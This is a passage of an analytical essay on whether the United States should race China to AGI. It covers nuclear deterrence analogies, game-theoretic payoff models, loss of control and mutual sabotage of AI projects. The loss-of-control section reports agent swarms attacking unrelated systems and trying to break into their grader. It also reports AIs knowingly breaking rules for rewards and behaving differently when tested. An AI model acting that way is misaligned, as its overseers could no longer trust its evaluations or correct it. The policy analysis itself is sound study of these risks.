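A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. AGI might help find them, but thousands of sensors, missiles and people would still have to work as intended. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37 per cent. Planners would add backups to improve these odds, but they could not rehearse the whole operation to measure the improvement, and if the strike failed, their country could lose several cities.

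The defender could also put out decoys, cut its command computers off from outside networks more strictly, and move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where hostile submarines could not follow. It could counter a missile shield with weapons that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Fearon points out that smugglers get large quantities of drugs past every border control, and a small nuclear device could travel the same way. Without AGI, Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

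AI would also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute article suggests that swarms of underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, and that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feeds. It predicts that any decisive lead in this contest will be brief and hard to judge while it lasts.

Fearon accepts that an AGI owner could still make threats, but doubts they would achieve much. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. China's leaders would presumably care more about staying in power than Americans would about removing them.

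The answer depends partly on what AGI is assumed to be able to do. Fearon likens the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics permits, including controlling the minds of a country's generals, no countermeasure works. He replies that racing would make little sense in such a world, since nobody could trust their own government with that power. He also argues that AGI would have limits. It could not predict the result of a general's coin toss in a private room, or reliably forecast how a war between the United States and China would go.

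Timing is a harder problem for Fearon's argument. Officials can tighten a computer network's security in weeks, but a new class of submarine takes many years. Fearon concedes that such delays could matter in a conventional war. He also concedes that an AGI able to block every enemy intrusion while disabling the enemy's communications could greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic. His case is therefore much stronger if nuclear powers start on the countermeasures before AGI arrives. They have had years of warning, and most of what he recommends would be sensible anyway.

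His argument also covers only the few countries with nuclear weapons. The owner of an AGI might be able to coerce or invade other states much as great powers did before 1945. Fearon expects early users of AI on the battlefield to be able to seize some territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He also mentions that better targeting could matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The first country to have AGI could therefore gain a lot without dominating its main rival. That is a reason to want AGI early, but it does not justify assuming that the country that comes second will lose its independence.

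*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous when it is driven by the belief that the first country to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever builds AGI first.

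### Theft, release and slow adoption

A monopoly on AGI could end even faster than the nuclear one did. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. A trained AI model is a computer file, and a thief who already has suitable chips could start using it almost immediately.

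The thief would still be somewhat behind the leader. A country with a tenth as many chips could run about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model. It would also have to steal again whenever the leader made a significant improvement, or learn enough from the first theft to improve the model itself.

A country may also have no monopoly on the first AGI, and so lose its advantage, if the company that builds it puts it on sale. Nobody sold atomic bombs to the public in 1946, but the companies building advanced AI sell access to it around the world, and some release open-weight models. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models only a generation behind the best were already free online. They also cite a count in which companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

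That would depend on whether the company chose to sell. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful than any they have released. The seven-month Chinese lag that Mahmood cited is based on published models, so it may understate the real gap. A company that stopped releasing its best models would also stop supplying the outputs that Chinese developers have been copying.

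Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower" and let the Americans do the expensive pioneering. This would make sense if China's leaders expected to catch up before the Americans could do anything irreversible with their lead.

Countries also take time to get much out of a technology once they have it. Mitre told the senators that in military history the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. The Modern War Institute article draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to argue that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that some countries absorbed them much better than others. An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but someone would still have to build the factories, settle budget disputes, train the units and find out what goes wrong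 in bad weather.

Unlike electricity, AGI could do much of the engineering and planning itself, which could shorten some of these delays. It would do less to speed up construction or resolve officials' disagreements over what they want. Delays also protect much less against cyberattacks, because a new way into an enemy's computers needs no factory. If AGI does produce a wonder weapon within months, the weapon is much more likely to be software than a shield of interceptors.

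### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead matters more when the technology is improving faster. Suppose that some capability, such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day, doubles at the same steady rate on both sides. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a six-month lead, the ratio is about 2.8 if the capability doubles every four months and 64 if it doubles every month.

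A 64-fold gap in research labour would produce a smaller gap in the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. If the computing stays the same, progress rises with the square root of the labour, so 64 times the labour gives eight times the pace. The table applies this to several doubling times and adds a case in which theft or release cuts the lead to one month.

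| Doubling time | Gap in research labour, six-month lead | Gap in pace of research, equal computing | Gap in research labour, one-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times | 2 times |

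These figures are illustrative, and real progress would be less smooth. If research suddenly sped up at a certain level of capability, the leader would reach that level first and pull away, and the follower would reach it six months later and speed up too. If progress later slowed, perhaps because both sides had run short of chips, the gap would shrink again. The leader would then be far ahead for only a limited period, and would have to use its lead during that time.

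A large lead is also not necessarily decisive. Before August 1949, the United States had many atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, but the Americans still lacked enough bombs and aircraft to defeat the Soviet Union quickly. Similarly, an AI that did 64 times as much research as a rival's AI would give its owner a decisive advantage only if some of that research could be used to disarm the rival, and if the owner could use it in time.

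### What would make a lead decisive

A lead in AGI would be decisive over a nuclear-armed rival only if several conditions held together. The leader would have to keep its models and methods from the rival for as long as it needed the lead. Progress during that period would have to be very fast, probably closer to doubling every month than every four months. The leader would have to turn its research into working weapons before the rival had its own AGI to help with countermeasures. Those weapons would have to remove the rival's nuclear deterrent, and the leader would have to be certain enough of this to risk its own cities. The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage or credibly threaten to use it. All of this assumes that the leader can control its AGI.

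The United States failed most of these tests in the 1940s. It lost its secrets, had too few bombs until late in its nuclear monopoly, and was unwilling to start a war. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent yet, so in that respect disarming it would have been easier than disarming China would be now.

The best recent evidence concerns the speed of progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the data include other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding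 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. AI progress comes partly from more chips and partly from better methods. If chips are not arriving any faster, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In her model, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so this takes four to nine times as much labour. Anthropic has already used up the easier ideas, so she puts the figure today at perhaps ten times. Staff informally reported about twelve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain.

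Self-accelerating research is therefore no longer speculative, which makes the second premise more plausible than when Aschenbrenner wrote. But doubling the pace of research only modestly increases the value of a lead. If a capability used to double every eight months and now doubles every four, a six-month lead grows from a 1.7-fold gap to a 2.8-fold one. The pace would have to quadruple from there to reach monthly doubling.

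That could happen soon. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She adds that it could slow down because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the human workforce grows slowly, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the present pace.

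Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. Disarming a nuclear power is very different, since nobody can practise it and much of the work is physical. METR's finding makes a large gap in research more likely, but it provides little evidence that such a gap would produce the kind of weapon Fearon doubts.

The study also hints at how easily a lead could be lost. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that rivals could narrow the gap by reading about its research, without stealing a model.

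## Is racing rational if AGI may escape control?

The race argument's fourth premise is that the AGI will do what the country that builds it wants. If it won't, getting AGI first doesn't help that country. Nobody in the Manhattan Project had to defend a similar premise. The scientists feared that the bomb would fail to explode or explode too early, but they had no reason to fear that it would pursue its own aims.

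### A weapon that acts for itself

An atomic bomb does nothing until people arm it, carry it and set it off, so a government can build a bigger one without making it harder to control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a superintelligence would not need "humans in the loop", and that much of its military value would come from acting without them. The abilities that would be most useful in a war, such as planning, hacking and deceiving an enemy, would also help an AI system escape its owner's control.

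The Manhattan Project's closest parallel to the fear of losing control of AGI was the worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Physicists settled the question by calculation, and the test in New Mexico confirmed the answer for later bombs of the same kind. AI developers have no such calculation, and a safe test of one model is weak evidence about the next, because the next will have abilities the first lacked.

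Rendall and colleagues explain why it is hard to give an AI the right goals. Developers train it with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the rewards. Training also reinforces what a system does without revealing why it does it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently once people are using it. A system could be dangerous without being hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Even a slightly wrong goal could therefore give it a reason to resist correction.

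By late 2026 developers had repeatedly failed to keep their AI systems within the limits they set. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the program grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

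Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he acknowledges that milder incidents have happened at his own company and across the industry. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by METR, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AIs now knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. They add that the most advanced systems can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently during them. If so, a developer's own safety tests may make a model look better behaved than it is.

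None of this shows how likely an AGI would be to escape for good. The agents in these incidents were much weaker than a superintelligence, and people stopped them. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such an AI could fail to gain power. The incidents do show that control is unsolved in practice. Aschenbrenner's claim that it is solvable is therefore a forecast, and a government that races is betting that it will come true in time.

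### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely that is. They accept two assumptions made by people who favour racing and work out what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Because they grant all this, Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power do not affect their argument. If he is right, there is less reason to race.

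On these assumptions, an American project would threaten the survival of the Chinese state, and China's leaders would know it. They might try to stop the project before it succeeded, with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to.
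- The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult because a project of this size needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
- China might expect to win, and so have no reason to attack. But then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that it was supposed to spend on safety.

Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American project helps China keep up, but if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

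Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: the United States could lose it, it could start a war, and people could lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack deliberately. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and a government seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues worry more about accidents and misjudgements. Faster weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis, which could tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launches. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. One of them might already have lost control of its weapons to a cyberattack it had not noticed. Taiwan, which makes a large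 share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to start.

A war by miscalculation seems more likely than a planned attack on data centres. It could start simply because leaders fear that the balance of power is about to shift, even if they are wrong about superintelligence.

If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it is also both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every foreign army could defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country would only get so far ahead if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave developers little time to invent new methods of control or check that the old ones still worked. Competition would also move people and money from safety research to making AI more capable. Rendall and colleagues add that where any of several developers can go ahead alone, the least cautious one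 decides for everybody. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The link between a decisive advantage and very fast progress is the weakest part of this argument. A country might instead pull ahead slowly, with plenty of time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival would then see defeat coming and steal the technology or attack. But attacking a nuclear power is very dangerous, as they acknowledge, so a rival might hesitate until it was too late.

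They also argue that a country could win the race, keep control of its superintelligence and still lose what it was defending. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligence would do so only if its developers had designed it to. A secret and hurried project is a bad place to work out which orders it should refuse. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an American monopoly could empower an American dictator.

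### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who favour racing often reply that the dangers may be real but nobody can stop. They are describing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back unless it expects the other to race.

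The paper illustrates this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round by the usual convention, but the text makes the intention clear.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Cooperation looks easy here because the example makes joint restraint worth five times as much as winning alone, an assumption many people in Washington would not accept.

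Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which building superintelligence is rational. In this case, American leaders put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent. They think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build a superintelligence if they hold back, and they consider that outcome as bad as human extinction. A government that cares only about survival would build, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome is better than 20 per cent.

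Some American officials talk as if a Chinese victory would be that bad. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

### When holding back pays

A simple example shows how much the case for racing depends on the risk of losing control. Suppose a government values winning the race with an AGI it controls at 100, both countries holding back at 70, a rival winning with an AGI that the rival controls at 20, and anyone losing control at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the winner loses control with probability *p*.

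A country that races alone can expect 100 × (1 − *p*). If both race, each can expect 60 × (1 − *p*), where 60 is the average of 100 and 20. A country that holds back while its rival races can expect 20 × (1 − *p*). If both hold back, each can expect 70 whatever the risk. The last column of the table shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back itself.

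| Risk of losing control | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 54 | 18 | Racing is always better |
| 30% | 70 | 42 | 14 | 100% |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 12 | 71% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 8 | 35% |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that expects its rival to hold back gets 90 by racing and 70 by holding back, so it races. At 40 per cent, racing alone is worth 60, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. The country now gains 10 by holding back if its rival does too, but loses 24 if the rival races, because it gets 12 instead of 36. It should therefore hold back only if the odds that its rival will do so are at least 24 to 10, or about 71 per cent.

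The game changes at the value of *p* where racing alone is worth as much as joint restraint. Here, 100 × (1 − *p*) = 70, so the threshold is 30 per cent. In general, the threshold is 1 − (value of joint restraint ÷ value of a controlled win). It rises to 50 per cent if joint restraint is worth only 50, perhaps because it would delay cures for diseases, and falls to 10 per cent if joint restraint is worth 90.

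This formula does not include the value of a rival's victory, so a government that agreed with Bessent and put that value at 0 instead of 20 would have the same threshold of 30 per cent. But because it feared a Chinese victory more, it would need stronger assurance that China was holding back. At a 40 per cent risk, it would need to be 75 per cent confident of this, up from 71. If it valued a Chinese victory at 50, it would need to be only 60 per cent confident.

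A country that expects to win may not want a pact even if it were sure its rival would comply. At a 10 per cent risk, racing is worth more than joint restraint if the country's chance of winning is above about 72 per cent. Once the risk passes 30 per cent, even a country certain to win would be better off with joint restraint.

The other dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe lower the threshold. If the chance of a home-grown dictatorship reduces the value of a controlled win to 80, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. If racing adds a 10 per cent risk of a war as bad as losing control, it falls to about 22 per cent. With both, it falls below 3 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate its benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. In this example,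 supporters would be setting *p* too low and the threshold too high.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge" of the risks. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

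The common-knowledge requirement matters because the two countries may disagree about the risk. If American leaders put it at 40 per cent and Chinese leaders at 10 per cent, the Americans would want a pact that both sides kept, but the Chinese would do better by breaking it. Knowing this, the Americans would race too. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments could build trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. That would work only if they also roughly agreed on how dangerous AGI is, and experts disagree about that.

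The example also assumes that the risk of losing control is the same whether one country races or two. A country racing alone could be more careful. Suppose it faces a 20 per cent risk alone and a 50 per cent risk in a race. Racing alone is then worth 80, more than joint restraint, while a race between two is worth only 30 to each. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the outcome is much worse. If competition made AI development even more reckless, a country could be better off letting its rival go ahead alone. With the original values, that happens when a second racer cuts the chance of keeping control to less than a third of what it would be with one.

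### Choosing how much risk to take

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already studied a race in which developers choose their own level of risk.

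In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

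A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds. An enmity of 0 means the team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The government in the payoff example, which put a rival's win at 20 out of 100, has an enmity of 0.8. Bessent's remark implies an enmity close to 1.

Each team cuts its precautions until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra chance of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's safety level is the upper limit on capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With two teams, an upper limit of 1 and an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it would be 80 per cent. With two teams and half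 the enmity, it would be zero.

A higher upper limit makes the race safer because teams then differ more in ability, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would set the United States back by only 1 or 2 per cent in a race it began with ten times China's computing power. If that is right, the United States would gain very little by dropping those precautions. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that any such gain would not last, because AI capabilities spread so fast. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

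The model's most surprising result is that good intelligence about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and an upper limit of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners that it would not have if it knew neither team's position. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build trust and reach an agreement.

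If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's case, since a longer lead does allow more caution. But a government could make the race just as safe by halving enmity as by doubling its lead. For example, a lead of 0.5 allows half of the possible precautions when enmity is 1, and all of them when enmity is 0.5.

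Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and list several ways to refine it. In the model, every team has the same level of enmity toward its rivals, and none prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about that preference, which the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed. Teams in the model also cannot drop out or sign a pact. Full precautions remove all danger in the model, but no AGI developer can promise that. A zero chance of disaster in the model therefore means only that competition adds no danger beyond what would remain if a single careful team built the AI.

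### Reasons to race anyway

In "Racing Toward Clarity", an essay in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among the writers who think AGI could prevent some wars that start from misperception or miscalculation, since it may be less prone than human leaders to emotion and faulty reasoning. AGI could also help countries monitor arms-control agreements.

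If this is right, the years before AGI may be more dangerous than the years after it, which is a reason to get through them quickly. But these benefits require an AGI that its owners can control and that both sides trust. Racing would shorten both the dangerous period and the time available to make the AGI controllable. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest for someone who already accepts the fourth premise.

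Distrust of China is a more common reason to race. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Leavy (2026) makes the same complaint in the title of a commentary, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. These are good objections to holding back alone, which is the worst choice in every row of the table. They do not apply to joint restraint unless China would cheat or refuse to take part.

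China's public response to the idea of slowing down was unfriendly. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese observer, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while asking Washington to restrict the chips and computing power China could buy. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

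Stan took these comments from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of China's official line than of its leaders' private calculations. Even so, they are unlikely to make American officials 71 per cent confident that China would hold back. The officials would need an independent way to check, such as inspections. The two governments have taken at least one small step towards trust. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes.

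### Amodei's middle position

Amodei both warns about losing control of AI and argues for staying ahead. In the September essay he says that, now that AI is helping to build its successors, it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

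Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever its competitors decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. His second essay also outlines legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

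But Amodei believes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the summary of the September essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because Chinese developers would take risks that American companies avoid and China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

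Armstrong and colleagues' model describes a similar choice. In a race where everyone knows everything and enmity is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead. Amodei's plan would therefore work if the lead were long enough for the safety research, but it may not be. He hopes for an extra year or two, but Mahmood estimated that Chinese models were only seven months behind American ones on average. The lead may be somewhat longer if American companies' unreleased models are counted. Amodei also wants to lengthen it by stopping sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic had also called for tighter export controls in July, warning that Chinese companies were closing the gap by copying American models without permission.

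Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei warns of AI that could escape human control and then, when discussing China, assumes that the same AI will obey whichever government owns it. Amodei partly answers this in the quoted passage, where he mentions the risk that Chinese developers would lose control. He seems to expect careful American companies to avoid that outcome, though his account of the summer's incidents includes failures at two of them.

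Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, since it has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Amodei's proposed law would take part of the decision about how to use a lead away from any one administration. He also notes that the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to his earlier proposal for outside evaluators.

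The hardest problem for Amodei's position is that it depends on both a long lead and China's eventual cooperation. Export controls may lengthen the lead, but Chinese commentators already cite them as a reason to distrust the offer to cooperate. Bauschard also warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window" and feel it had to act before the advantage became permanent. If the lead is too short for the safety research, Amodei would have to choose between slowing down further, which he thinks would let China pull ahead, and building or releasing systems he does not yet know how to control.

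## Deterrence and arms control as other lessons from nuclear history

Amodei's plan leaves the leading country to decide how much of its lead to use for safety. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, objects to a Manhattan Project for AGI mainly because it argues that the country's rivals would not wait for that decision. A government that moved its best researchers and most of its chips to one guarded site would reveal its goal and give its rivals a target.

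The paper draws on nuclear history as much as Aschenbrenner does, but on the decades when both superpowers had the bomb.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. This condition, mutual assured destruction, made starting a nuclear war suicidal, so neither side had to trust the other's good intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each country refrains from building superintelligence because it expects the other to sabotage any attempt.

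An American superintelligence project would endanger China whether it succeeded or failed. If the Americans controlled the result, they could dominate China, and if they lost control of it, China would suffer along with everyone else. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not it believed people could control an AGI, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

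Sabotage would probably start small, with spies finding out how far the project had got. Hackers might then spoil a training run in a way that looked like an ordinary fault. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the computers or their power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the two countries are already close to this situation. To make it safer, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

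Katzke and Futerman expected similar attacks and counted them as a drawback of racing. MAIM uses the threat of such attacks to prevent the race, which is why *Against racing to AGI* classes it as an alternative to racing. If MAIM worked, both countries would slow down.

An important weakness of the Cold War comparison is that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes. Attacks on bomb programmes are closer precedents. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs blew up the equipment that made heavy water for the German project, and American bombers hit the same plant that November. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and many historians think the raid pushed Iraq into a larger, secret programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, which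 Iran then replaced.

None of these attackers risked nuclear retaliation, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. Great powers at peace behaved more cautiously. Truman's government rejected a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites but let China test its bomb.

### Seeing the project and knowing when to attack

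A country can deter a rival's AI project only if it can detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and help analysts estimate its electricity use, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a superintelligence. Even METR's evaluators, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much faster its models were improving. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

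Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a real attempt at superintelligence in any year. An agency detects 80 per cent of real attempts and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 30 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, and the rest could lead a state to attack a nuclear power that had made no such attempt.

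Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* pays particular attention to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. That is a sensible place for a limit, but companies are approaching it gradually. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and there may be no single day when it goes from assisting researchers to replacing them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its *Refining MAIM* accepts *Superintelligence Strategy*'s picture of the strategic situation but argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could hold back progress well enough to make the threat credible.

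In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford adds that the victim of sabotage may not know who was responsible. A training run could fail because of Chinese hackers or a tired engineer's mistake. This confusion helps an attacker that wants to avoid retaliation, but not one that wants to send a warning.

The better security Aschenbrenner wanted could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

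Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They restate the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that the right measures could turn it into a system of deterrence. They treat unclear red lines as a reason to negotiate clearer ones. This is a fair reply on visibility and thresholds, because governments could work on both. It is less convincing on escalation, because even a clearly stated threat to bomb a data centre is a threat to attack a nuclear power.

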